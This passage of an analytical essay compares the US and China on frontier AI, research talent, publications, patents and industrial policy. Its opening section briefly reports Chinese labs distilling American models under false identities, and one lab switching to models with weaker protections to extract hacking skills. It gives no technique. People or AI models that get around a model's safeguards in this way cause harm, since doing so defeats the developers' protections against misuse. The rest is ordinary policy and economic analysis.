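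The safeguards also didn't prevent Moonshot from releasing K3.1 Pro in October, 52 days behind the American frontier. Moonshot may have trained that model on answers it saved in the spring and summer, which safeguards can't take back. GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will be better evidence. If safeguards matter a great deal, both should be further behind the frontier at launch than the models they replace were.

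Safeguards at one company can also push distillers towards another. Anthropic reports that Z.ai gave up trying to extract hacking skills from its Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's model because it thought their protections were weaker. Reuters' source says Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models. CNAS wants American companies to share warning signs with one another, but they are cautious because competition law limits cooperation between rivals and privacy law limits what they can disclose about customers.

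### Whose ideas are they?

DeepSeek and Moonshot have both published methods that developers in the West now use. In February 2024, DeepSeek described GRPO, a simpler way to train a model by trial and error. The model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average and discourages those that score below it. GRPO saves memory because it doesn't need the second network that older methods used to estimate the expected score. Hugging Face added GRPO to its free training software, and the Allen Institute for AI has used it for its own models.

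The paper on R1 also contains evidence that a model can learn to reason without a teacher's worked examples. DeepSeek took V3 and trained it only by rewarding correct answers in a set format. The model's score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, and other groups soon reproduced the effect on small models. DeepSeek later told reviewers for *Nature* that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI, though V3's web data included text written by other models. The American agencies say that DeepSeek used distillation for both V3 and R1. The accusation could be true even if the method works, because the released R1 went through further stages of training.

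Moonshot's best-known contribution builds on Muon, a training algorithm that the American researcher Keller Jordan devised in 2024 and shared openly. In February 2025 Moonshot showed how to make Muon work for large models and reported that it needed about half the compute of the standard algorithm. PyTorch, the programming toolkit that began at Meta and that most AI researchers use, added Muon later that year. GRPO also builds on American work, since it simplifies a method that OpenAI published in 2017.

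Publication is a poor guide to who thought of a method first, because American laboratories may have used similar methods privately for months. But the papers do show that leading Chinese developers understand their methods well enough to improve them, so s is well above zero in China. Losing access to American teacher models would slow these developers down but not stop them.

American developers distil too. Google and Meta have used their own larger models to train smaller ones, a practice Anthropic calls routine. In 2023 Stanford researchers trained a small model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. Nvidia has trained some of its Nemotron models partly on answers from DeepSeek-R1, whose licence allows it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, so the dispute is about permission and false identities. When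 American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against actual theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific.

### The price of secrecy

The West could go further and stop publishing its methods. The United States considered this during the Cold War. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the physicist Dale Corson found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through open scientific exchange. The panel recommended narrow restrictions in a few fields and argued that the country's safety depended more on staying ahead than on keeping secrets.

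Secrecy also slows the people who keep the secrets. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. Daniel P. Gross, an economic historian at Duke University, found that the orders kept the inventions hidden, but that fewer later inventions built on them.

The catch-up model shows how the two effects trade off. In its illustrative fast field, the frontier grows at g = 1, while the follower borrows at c = 2 and makes its own progress at s = 0.5, which gives a lead of 2.7 months. If secrecy cuts borrowing by a quarter, to c = 1.5, the lead grows to about 3.5 months. But American laboratories also learn from one another's papers and former employees, so secrecy could slow the frontier too. If g falls to 0.79, the lead is back at 2.7 months and everyone progresses more slowly. In this example, secrecy lengthens the lead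 only if it slows the leader by less than about a fifth.

Safeguards against distillation probably do much less harm than that, because American laboratories seldom depend on bulk answers from one another's models. They do hinder outside researchers, who can no longer read the reasoning of the models they study. Ending the open release of papers and weights would do more harm. American universities can't afford to train frontier models, and many of their researchers already work with Chinese open models, as the Stanford team did with Qwen.

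## Does China's larger supply of people and research decide the matter?

A country needs to do its own research to catch up with the technological leader, and research takes people. China had 1.405 billion people at the end of 2025, about four times as many as the United States. It also passed the US in research spending in 2024, adjusted for price differences between the two countries, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026*, an official review for the president and Congress.

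| | China | United States | US allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,405 million | About 340 million | About 800 million |
| Research and development, 2024 | $1,028 billion | $1,009 billion | Roughly $1,200 billion |
| Science and engineering doctorates a year | 53,000 (2022) | 45,000 (2023) | Over 60,000 |
| Share of scientific articles, 2024 | 31% | 12% | Over 25% |

The last column is a rough sum of national figures for the European Union, Britain, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia. With these allies, the US has about four-fifths of China's population and does roughly twice as much research. This slightly overstates the West's research, because its governments often pay for the same work several times over. But a Chinese chipmaker competes with Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese engineers as well as American ones, so the combined figure is the right comparison for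 chips. The American column is a better guide for AI models, though American firms hire from around the world.

China spends slightly more on research than the US only after adjusting for China's lower prices. According to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the country spent 3.93 trillion yuan on research in 2025, about $550 billion at the market exchange rate. The National Science Board's figure for 2024 is nearly twice that because it accounts for how much more a yuan buys in China. The adjustment is fair for salaries, but a laboratory that imports a microscope pays the world price. Basic research gets 7% of China's research spending, compared with 15% of America's, so even after the adjustment China spends about half as much on it as the US.

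China is further ahead in undergraduates, awarding around two million first degrees in science and engineering a year, roughly twice the American number. In 2024, students on temporary visas earned 38% of American doctorates in science and engineering and 61% of those in computing. China could still expand its research workforce a great deal, since it employs only about four researchers per thousand workers, compared with about ten in the US and 17 in South Korea.

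### When the shrinking population reaches the laboratories

China's population fell in 2025 for the fourth year running. *China's birth rate falls to lowest on record* (Oman Observer, 2026) reports 7.92 million births that year, 1.62 million fewer than the year before, and cites a United Nations projection that the population will fall to about 800 million by 2100. People aged 60 or older already make up 23% of the population.

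The number of children in each school year today shows when the decline will reach research. The dates below rest on the assumption that students start university at 18 and finish a doctorate about ten years later.

| Group in 2025 | Size | Reach university | Finish a doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children starting lower secondary school | 18.5 million | 2031 | 2041 |
| Children starting primary school | 14.6 million | 2037 | 2047 |
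| Newborn babies | 7.9 million | 2043 | 2053 |

Chinese universities should have plenty of applicants until the mid-2030s, and the supply of new doctorates need not fall before the 2040s. After that the drop is steep, because 57% fewer children were born in 2025 than started lower secondary school that year.

China could offset some of this by sending a larger share of young people to university. In 2025 it admitted 1.44 million postgraduates, about 9% of an age group of roughly 16 million. To admit as many from the babies born in 2025, it would have to take 18% of them. Universities that take a larger share of each age group will presumably have to admit weaker students.

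China's total number of researchers will hold up longer than the number of new ones, because a career lasts 35 years or more. People who retire in the 2030s grew up when few Chinese went to university. In 1990 Chinese universities admitted about 600,000 students, and in 2025 they admitted 10.7 million, including those on vocational courses. Until about the middle of the century, a much better-educated generation will replace each one that retires.

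Japan is a useful precedent for how ageing affects research. It had about two million 18-year-olds in 1992 and has roughly half as many now, yet it employs more researchers than it did then. But fewer Japanese students start doctorates than in the early 2000s, and Japan's share of the world's most-cited papers has fallen. Ageing may have contributed to this relative decline.

An ageing population could hurt Chinese research sooner by diverting money from laboratories to pensions and health care. But some of America's most important allies have the same problem. China had 5.6 births per thousand people in 2025, while South Korea and Taiwan, which make most of the world's AI memory and processors, had fewer than five. The US is in a better position mainly because it attracts immigrants.

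### Where the best AI researchers work

The best-known attempt to count elite AI researchers is the Global AI Talent Tracker by MacroPolo, the research arm of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. MacroPolo looked at 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine-learning conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions, and used the country of each researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. It repeated the count for the 2022 conference.

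| Share of authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |

In 2019, 56% of the authors with Chinese first degrees worked or studied at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. MacroPolo didn't publish that split for 2022, but the table has enough data to estimate it. If nearly everyone at a Chinese institution had taken their first degree in China, about six in ten of the authors with Chinese first degrees were at Chinese institutions in 2022.

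These figures are four years old, and conference papers are becoming a worse guide to talent because American companies publish less than they used to. The figures still show that the US has relied heavily on people from China. All 11 researchers Meta named for its new superintelligence laboratory in 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, describes the same reliance across the American industry.

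Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in the 2019 sample who were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in junior research posts.

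That is a loss of little more than 2% a year, despite visa delays, a pandemic and several prosecutions of Chinese scientists that later collapsed. But a few departures can matter. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot, and another also started a company.

The DeepSeek studies seem to contradict this. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (April 2025) traced the careers of the 223 people behind the company's first five papers. Only 24% had ever held an American affiliation, and 63% of those had spent just one year in the US. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations could be found, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only in China. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% were now in China.

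The update goes too far in presenting this as America's failure to retain researchers. Someone who moved from Beijing to Stanford and then to Google would not appear on a DeepSeek paper, so the sample leaves out most of the people America kept. Sheehan and Zhuang found that few researchers had left because they started with those in America, while Johnston and Zegart started with a Chinese company, so it is unsurprising that most of its authors lived in China.

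Their stronger finding is that more than half of the DeepSeek authors with known careers never needed a foreign university or employer, so stricter visa rules would not have stopped them. The update also reports that the authors' median number of citations rose from 249 to 681 in a year, but part of that rise comes from citations of DeepSeek's own papers.

Recruitment is probably a larger problem for America than retention. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned AI doctorates in America up to 2018 stayed at least five years. Among foreigners who earned American doctorates in any science or engineering field, about three-quarters stay at least five years and about two-thirds stay ten, according to the National Science Board. America therefore needs few newcomers to keep its pool of talent the same size, but it needs more to keep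 its share as the field grows. In September 2026 Zegart and Johnston warned in *The 2026 US Talent Report* that America's advantages over China in developing, attracting and retaining talent were narrowing rapidly.

### Visas and recruitment

The National Science Board reports that the number of international students taking science and engineering degrees in the US fell by 9% between 2024 and 2025, mostly because master's enrolment fell by 24%. The US was already losing ground between 2017 and 2023, when its total number of foreign students in all subjects fell by 3% while Germany's rose by 63%, Britain's by 72% and Canada's by 85%. Some of the students the US lost are therefore still in the West, but further from the companies that build frontier models.

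The H-1B is the main American work visa for graduates. Congress limits it to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Universities are exempt from the limit, but companies must enter a lottery. In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 charge for each new petition, which the White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025) describes as a step to protect American workers.

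Courts have disagreed about the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. In December 2025 a judge in Washington upheld it, ruling that the president may restrict the entry of foreigners when he finds their entry harmful, according to the immigration law firm Fragomen. In June 2026 a Massachusetts judge struck it down in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). Four days later he suspended his ruling so that the government could appeal, according to the law firm Klasko (2026). An appeals court then refused to keep the fee in force during the appeal (Reuters' *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026)). In the autumn a second judge, in California, threw out the policies behind the fee because the agencies had skipped required procedures, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*.

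The fee probably did little harm to the leading AI laboratories. Official guidance exempted most foreign students already in the US who were switching to a work visa, and $100,000 is a small part of the cost of employing a top AI researcher. The fee was a much bigger obstacle for a university or start-up hiring from abroad. The uncertainty may have done more harm than the fee, since students choosing where to do a five-year doctorate cannot know what the rules will be when they finish. Sheehan and Zhuang also cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

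China has tried to attract scientists from abroad. After American investigators began looking into members of the Thousand Talents Plan, Chinese officials stopped publicising it, and later programmes have worked more quietly. Recruits can receive several million yuan in bonuses and housing subsidies. In October 2025 China also introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign graduates in science and technology come without a job offer.

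These programmes have brought back good scientists but rarely the very best. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Shi Dongbo, Liu Weichen and Wang Yanbo found that scientists who accepted offers from the Young Thousand Talents programme were highly productive, but that the most productive candidates tended to stay abroad. Those who returned published more papers as heads of their own teams than similar scientists who stayed overseas, because China gave them more money and larger groups. When the programme began in 2010, returning to China meant leaving the research frontier. That is less true in AI today, because China has companies working close to the frontier.

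Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, argues that America has gained more than it has lost from four decades of educating Chinese students. The Carnegie results support him on top AI researchers. Excluding every Chinese student would have kept out Yang Zhilin, but also the 87 who stayed.

### Papers and patents

Measures of research output show a much larger Chinese lead than measures of talent do. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, tracks which country produces the most papers among the 10% most cited in each field. In the tracker's December 2025 edition, China came first in 66 of 74 technologies and the US in eight. In ASPI's data for 2003 to 2007, the US came first in 60 of 64.

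The Nature Index counts articles in about 145 leading journals of natural and health science and divides the credit among the authors' institutions. China's score for 2024 was about 32,000 and America's about 22,000. China's papers are concentrated in chemistry and the physical sciences, and America's in biology and medicine.

The National Science Board's figures are more favorable to the US because they compare the share, not the number, of each country's papers that rank among the world's most-cited 1%. The US and the EU still score higher than China on this measure. But China publishes about 2.6 times as many papers as the US, so it has more papers in the top 1% unless an American paper is at least 2.6 times as likely to reach it.

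Scientists cite their compatriots more than others, which makes citations a less reliable measure of how useful a paper was to other scientists. *Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) measured how much this distorts citation rankings, using 202 million citations of 3.75 million articles published in 461 top journals between 2000 and 2021. Chinese papers received 57.2% of their citations from China, and American papers received 37.1% of theirs from the US.

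A large country will naturally supply many of its own citations, so Qiu and colleagues subtracted the share that its size would predict:

home bias = share of citations from home − share of the world's papers

China's home bias in citations was 42.3 percentage points. Iran and India had the next highest, at 23.2 each, and the US had 15.9. China had the strongest home bias in 18 of 20 fields, and neither distance nor language explained it. Correcting for home bias moved China from second place in total citations to fourth, behind the US, Britain and Germany.

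The same figures give a rough idea of how far to discount other rankings. Based on size alone, China should have supplied 14.9% of the citations of its papers (57.2 − 42.3), and other countries the remaining 85.1%. Out of every 100 citations, 42.8 came from abroad. If those 42.8 made up 85.1% of the total, the total would be about 50. The same calculation for the US gives about 80. Correcting for home bias therefore halves China's citations and cuts America's by a fifth, so a Chinese lead in citations would remain only if it were larger than about 1.6 to 1.

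Home bias in citations could overturn a narrow Chinese lead in ASPI's tracker, but many of the leads are much larger. In the 2023 edition, China had about 65% of the top papers on electric batteries and the US about 12%, a gap too large for home bias to overturn. Home bias also has no direct effect on the Nature Index, which doesn't count citations.

The correction may be too harsh as well. It treats extra citations from home as a distortion, although Chinese battery researchers may cite each other because they do the best work. It also doesn't show whether Chinese scientists cite each other too much or foreigners cite them too little. An earlier paper on chemistry by the same researchers, *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022), found that American chemists cited Chinese articles half as often as those from other countries, and that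 a smaller gap remained between papers of similar quality. If American scientists are ignoring good Chinese work, that is a weakness in American science and limits how much the United States can learn from China. The researchers' ranking also covers two decades in which China's share of articles in the top journals rose from 1.1% to 25.8%, so it is a poor guide to the position now. In Noahpinion's *Is the West falling behind in science?*, the economist Noah Smith is also cautious about the citation figures but accepts that China now leads in the applied physical sciences.

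A bigger problem with these measures is that leading in research papers doesn't guarantee leading in products. In ASPI's 2023 tracker, China had about 48% of the top papers on advanced aircraft engines, a category that includes hypersonic flight, and the US had about 12%, but Chinese airliners still fly on Western engines. In 2024 ASPI also ranked China first in research on advanced chip design and manufacturing, though the Chinese chipmaker SMIC is at least five years behind Taiwan's TSMC. In both industries, the most important knowledge is in factories that don't publish it. Western firms also have less reason to publish, while Chinese universities have long rewarded staff for publishing.

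Patents exaggerate China's position further. Inventors in China received three-quarters of the world's AI patents in 2024, according to the National Science Board. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) gives a share of 69.7% for 2023, though the two sources may not count in the same way. These totals include inventions patented only in China. American AI companies often keep their inventions secret instead of patenting them, and American courts have made software harder to patent since 2014.

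For years, Chinese local governments also paid people to file patents. In 2015 Dang Jianwei and Kazuyuki Motohashi estimated that these subsidies had raised the number of patents by more than 30%, and that some of the subsidies encouraged low-quality applications. If subsidies inflated China's AI patent count by 30%, removing the excess would reduce its share from 75% to about 70%, so subsidies alone don't explain the lead.

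Patent quality explains more. Among AI patents from 2021, American ones were the most likely to be in the world's most-cited 1%, although their lead had shrunk since 2010. Beijing seems to agree that China had too many poor patents, because in 2021 it told local governments to phase out the subsidies by 2025. In 2025 China granted 27% fewer utility models, a cheap kind of patent for minor improvements, and 7% fewer invention patents. Stricter examination may explain some of the fall.

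### Many good researchers or a few great ones?

Seven DeepSeek papers had 356 authors in total, 31 of whom worked on all seven. Those 356 people equal less than 1% of the science and engineering doctorates that China awards in a year. China and the United States both have far more trained people than their frontier laboratories need, so China's larger number of graduates can't by itself explain much about who has the best model.

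A bigger population should also contain more exceptional people. If talent is equally common everywhere, a country with four times as many people has four times as many at any level, provided it finds and trains them. America has responded by recruiting from the whole world. On a bell curve, a small advantage in selection makes a bigger difference at higher levels of ability.

Suppose one country's researchers are better on average than another's by half a standard deviation, the usual measure of a group's spread. The table shows how many times as many researchers per head the first country has above a given level.

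| Level, as reached in the other country | Ratio per head |
|---|---|
| 1 in 44 | 2.9 |
| 1 in 740 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 32,000 | 7.3 |

A rival with four times as many researchers would have more good ones but fewer great ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure research talent this precisely. The example shows why the US can have the strongest AI laboratories despite having fewer graduates, and why a fall in the quality of its immigrants would hurt it more than a fall in their number.

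DeepSeek's core team is evenly strong, while a few very highly cited people stand out at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US think tank warns of "reverse brain drain" in China's AI sector*. OpenAI has had better models but also many more chips, so comparing the two can't show which kind of team works better. Yao Shunyu, who has worked in both China and the West, named chipmaking capacity and software, rather than talent, as China's bottlenecks, according to Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China's growing technological ambitions*. He thought a Chinese company could lead the world in AI within three to five years.

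Having more researchers and engineers matters more in manufacturing, where progress comes from many small improvements. BYD says it employs over 100,000 people in research and development, more than twice ASML's entire workforce. Progress also takes more people than it used to. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom of Stanford and three colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip required 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If that trend continues, small countries will find it harder to keep up alone, and the West will need its allies' engineers even more.

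China's larger supply of people and research therefore helps it most in batteries, cars and electronics, where it already leads, and least in frontier AI models. The Soviet Union had more scientists and engineers than the US by the 1970s, but that didn't give it the technological lead.

### If AI does the research

AI systems already do part of a researcher's work, including writing code, running experiments and proving theorems. If they come to do most of it, the number of human researchers will matter less and the number of chips more. A simple model shows how quickly the balance could change. Let research output depend on people and compute:

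output = people^a × compute^(1−a)

where a is the weight of people, between 0 and 1. Suppose China has twice as many researchers as the US, as it has in first degrees, and the US has seven times as much compute. China does more research only if

2^a > 7^(1−a)

which requires a to be above 0.74. People would have to matter about three times as much as compute before China's larger workforce outweighed America's chips. That may be true in some sciences, but it is unlikely in AI, where developers complain constantly about a shortage of chips.

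Now let some of the chips run AI researchers. Count the American workforce as 1 and the Chinese one as 2, and suppose that AI adds 7m researchers in the US and m in China, in proportion to their compute. The two workforces are equal when

1 + 7m = 2 + m

so m is one-sixth. At that point AI has slightly more than doubled America's research workforce and added only 8% to China's. China's advantage in people would be gone well before AI had replaced human researchers.

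The model assumes that both countries use equally good AI and devote the same share of their chips to research. American AI would probably be some months ahead, but American companies have far more customers to serve, which could leave a smaller share of their chips for research. Chinese firms might get more out of each chip, as DeepSeek did with V3. The calculation also leaves out Europe and Japan, which have many researchers but little compute of their own and would gain less than the US unless they could rent American chips.

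Automation would weaken China's current advantage in numbers of researchers, but it would also make losing that advantage later less harmful. China's supply of young researchers will not shrink before the 2040s, and by then AI may be able to make up for the loss.

Physical research is harder to speed up. A wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced chip factory, so even if an AI system proposes a thousand new recipes in a day, testing them still takes months. A new battery has to go through hundreds of charging cycles before anyone knows how long it will last. When AI makes ideas plentiful, progress is limited by the capacity to test them, which gives an advantage to whoever owns the most factories and test lines. That means Taiwan, South Korea and the US in chips, and China in batteries, electric cars and solar panels.

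## Does state-directed industrial policy give China the advantage?

China's large supply of engineers helps it most in manufacturing, where the government has also spent decades steering money towards chosen industries. This industrial policy combines subsidies, cheap credit, state purchases and regulation. It has helped make China the world's largest producer of ships, solar panels and electric cars, but it has achieved much less in advanced chips, which matter most for AI.

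### How the system works

Beijing announces priorities in five-year plans and industry plans, and lower levels of government make most of the remaining policy. Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, used a language model to sort three million government documents from 2000 to 2022 and found 768,387 that dealt with industrial policy. Provinces issued 45% of them, cities 39% and the central government 13%.

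Chinese cities compete for factories. They can offer cheap land, tax refunds, loans from state banks and investment from funds they control. Officials have a personal reason to compete because their promotion often depends on output targets. Hefei, an inland provincial capital, is the best-known success. In 2020, state investors led by the city paid 7 billion yuan for about a quarter of the Chinese business of NIO, an electric carmaker that was running out of money. They made a large profit when it recovered.

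China's governments also find customers for its manufacturers. Cities bought electric buses and taxis, and for years a car qualified for subsidies only if its battery was Chinese. Chinese airlines, most of them state-owned, have bought no foreign regional jets since deliveries of China's own model began in 2015, although that model burns more fuel and has a shorter range than its rivals.

The weakness of this system is that cities copy one another. Fang and colleagues found that cities in the same province often back the same industries, and that imitating a pioneering city frequently fails or does harm. New leaders also tend to bring along the priorities of their previous posts. Too many firms end up making the same thing, and a price war follows. Most Chinese electric car and battery companies lose money. In *Huang Yiping*, a translated interview from The East is Read, the Peking University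 economist blames local governments' investment binges for price-cutting that also lowers quality and discourages innovation. Since July 2025 Beijing has campaigned against what Chinese people call involution, competition that exhausts everyone without benefiting anyone.

Price wars can produce formidable competitors, because only the firms with the lowest costs can survive on thin margins. But local governments often keep failing local firms alive, which makes the shake-out slow and expensive.

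### The chip funds, Made in China 2025 and AI Plus

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, buys shares in chip companies. The central government and state-owned investors put in 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.2 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The fund has backed SMIC and YMTC, a Wuhan memory maker whose chips Apple considered for the iPhone in 2022. That year China's anti-corruption agency put the fund's president and several managers under investigation.

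Local government investments did even worse. HSMC, a Wuhan company backed by a district government, announced a 128-billion-yuan project to make 7-nanometre chips. The company ran out of money in 2020 and closed without making any chips for sale.

China's state-led investment in chips of all kinds had passed $150 billion by 2024, according to *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a scorecard by the staff of a commission that advises the US Congress on China. That is about three times the funding in the American CHIPS Act. Spread over a decade, however, it comes to about $15 billion a year, whereas TSMC alone spent about $41 billion on factories and equipment in 2025.

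In 2015 Beijing chose ten sectors to develop under its Made in China 2025 plan, and an official advisory body then published more than 250 targets for them. Blaugher and colleagues checked China's market share, its use of domestically made parts and its mastery of specific products. They judge that China broadly met its goals in half of the sectors.

| Field | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chinese makers supply half the home market by 2020 | 16.6% in 2020 |
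| Chipmaking machines | Half the home market by 2020 | 16% in late 2024 |
| Renewable and nuclear power equipment | Over 80% of the home market by 2025 | Over 80% in solar, over 95% in wind |
| Medical devices | Hospitals buy 70% of advanced devices from Chinese makers | From 26% (imaging) to 52% (life support) in 2024 |
| New medicines | Foreign regulators approve 5 to 10 by 2025 | American regulators have approved 7 |

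Other assessments differ. The South China Morning Post counted 86% of the targets as met, while the European Union's chamber of commerce in China found the country leading in only three of the ten sectors. Targets can also be a poor measure of progress. The chip targets were based on far too optimistic forecasts, so missing them hides real progress in older kinds of chip, where China's share of world capacity rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. The wind power target overstates progress, since Chinese firms already had over 95% of their home market when the plan began.

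According to Blaugher and colleagues, China did well where foreign firms had shared their technology or where progress came from improving production on the factory floor. It did badly where a few foreign firms guarded the key know-how or where advances depended on basic research. In the catch-up model, this means industrial policy is good at raising c, the speed of borrowing, but less good at raising s, the follower's own progress.

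AI Plus, which China's cabinet published in August 2025, sets targets for using technology rather than making it. It calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach over 70% of their potential users by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, in fields from factories to public services. The plan doesn't define what counts as use, so Chinese officials could meet the targets by installing software that nobody needs, much as Soviet factories met their targets for processors by neglecting printers and disk drives.

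The state had little to do with choosing China's best AI developers. In 2017 it named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek as a national AI team, and a year later it added SenseTime, a facial-recognition firm. Of these, only Alibaba is a major developer of open-weight models. A hedge fund funded DeepSeek, and Moonshot raised its money from venture investors and internet companies. Z.ai has more state backing, with several city governments among its shareholders.

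### What the money buys

Nobody publishes a total for China's industrial subsidies, so economists have to estimate it. *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, uses listed companies' accounts and the national land registry to estimate that cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap land for favoured sectors total about 4% of GDP a year. An earlier, deliberately cautious estimate in CSIS's *Red Ink* put the cost of industrial policy at no less than 1.73% of GDP in 2019, more than China's defence budget. The IMF puts the European Union's state aid at about 1.5% of GDP in 2022. Chinese officials dispute the IMF's estimates of both the scale of the support and the waste involved, according to The Edge Singapore.

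At 4% of GDP, China's spending on industrial policy in 2025 would be about 5.6 trillion yuan. All three rounds of the Big Fund combined would cover less than seven weeks of that spending. The total would also exceed the 3.93 trillion yuan that China spent on research and development that year, although some spending counts toward both figures.

Garcia-Macia and colleagues then modelled how these policies affect the allocation of workers and capital. Subsidised firms produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers make others produce too little. Together these distortions lower the output China gets from its workers and capital by about 1.2%. This loss is in the level of output, not in yearly growth, and equals about three months' growth at the 5% that the IMF (2026) reports for 2025. The estimate covers only misallocation, so it leaves out anything firms learned because of the subsidies.

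#### Ships

*Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025), the most detailed study of a single industry, covers Chinese shipyards from 1998 to 2014. The subsidies were secret, so the researchers inferred them from the yards' behaviour, estimating how much each yard's costs of building ships, expanding or entering the business fell after government support began in 2006. They then simulated the world shipbuilding industry with and without the subsidies.

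China's support for its shipbuilders is estimated at 624 billion yuan ($91 billion). It raised the country's share of the world market from 29% to 42%, and 70% of the extra output displaced production in Japan and South Korea. Yet every 100 yuan of subsidy raised Chinese shipbuilders' lifetime profits by only 18 yuan.

| Kind of subsidy | Amount (billion yuan) | Extra profit per 100 yuan, if used alone |
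|---|---|---|
| For new firms, such as cheap land | 431 | 32 |
| For production, such as cheap steel | 156 | 50 |
| For investment, such as long-term loans | 37 | 74 |
| All three together | 624 | 18 |

China spent the most on helping new shipyards enter the industry, the least effective of its three kinds of shipbuilding support. This help attracted small, inefficient yards, many of which closed after the financial crisis. Support for production and investment went mainly to efficient yards that could spread their costs over more ships. The three kinds together were less effective than any one alone, because support for production and investment also kept the inefficient new yards in business.

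The timing of the subsidies and the choice of yards mattered too. The government paid out 90% of the money during the boom of 2006 to 2008, when yards were already full. In the simulations, support for production and investment returned 70 yuan per 100 spent in the slump that followed and 38 in the boom. In 2013 officials set a standard for the yards they would favour, and their first list named 60. Of the 56 that the researchers had data on, only 31 were among the 56 yards their model ranked as most profitable.

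#### Solar panels

*Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) is much more favourable about solar subsidies. Chinese cities introduced these subsidies at different times, so the researchers compared each city that had them with similar cities that did not. They report that the subsidies raised a city's solar patents by 64% and that the know-how spread to firms in other cities.

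Using a model of the whole economy, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues estimate that China's solar subsidies explain 40% to 50% of the changes in solar innovation, revenue and prices between 2004 and 2020. Each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens about $1.65 in benefits, before counting the gains from less pollution. All kinds of subsidy paid off, but those for innovation were the best value. China could have had the same benefits for much less money by spending more on innovation and less on production and installation.

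Unlike shipbuilding, solar manufacturing was young, and firms had a lot to learn by doing. Barwick and colleagues found no sign that Chinese shipyards learned from one another, since most built types of ship the industry already understood well.

#### Listed companies

*Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on which Chinese firms receive subsidies. Since 2007, Chinese law has required listed companies to disclose the cash subsidies they receive and the reasons for them. These subsidies grew from $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018. The paper sorts them by purpose and examines how they relate to each company's productivity.

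In China, a company's size predicted its government subsidies better than its productivity did, according to SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, a Stanford University summary. Less productive companies received more subsidies, and their productivity then grew more slowly. Even subsidies for research or new equipment brought no gain in productivity. Subsidies were associated with higher employment, though, which suggests that officials often paid firms to keep people in work.

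Branstetter and colleagues rightly do not claim that the subsidies caused the slowdown, because the government may have been rescuing firms that were already struggling. Their data also leave out cheap credit and land, tax breaks, and all unlisted companies, including Huawei throughout the period and CATL for much of it.

Good administration seems to help industrial policy succeed. Chen and Tang point out in *When China's Industrial Policy Works* that one powerful ministry was in charge of high-speed rail, while several ministries, trade associations and local governments shared responsibility for cars. But solar power had no such ministry either, and the cities' uncoordinated efforts still worked.

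### Does waste matter if the aim is strategic?

China's shipbuilding subsidies returned only 18% of the money spent, which would be a heavy loss for an investor, but Chinese planners wanted the world's largest shipbuilding industry. The subsidies did better by that measure, since each yuan spent on production or investment brought in about 1.5 yuan of extra sales. Cheaper ships also lowered freight rates by about 6% and raised China's trade by $144 billion a year. The subsidies came to $11.3 billion a year, so they paid for themselves if China gained at least eight cents from each extra dollar of trade. The same state-owned yards build warships, and their naval output rose several-fold in those years.

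Xi Jinping stated the strategic aim in an April 2020 speech, saying China must "tighten international production chains' dependence on China". The threat to withhold rare earths and battery technology has a value to Beijing that doesn't appear in company accounts. A chip industry that keeps working under an embargo is also valuable to Beijing, even if it never makes a profit.

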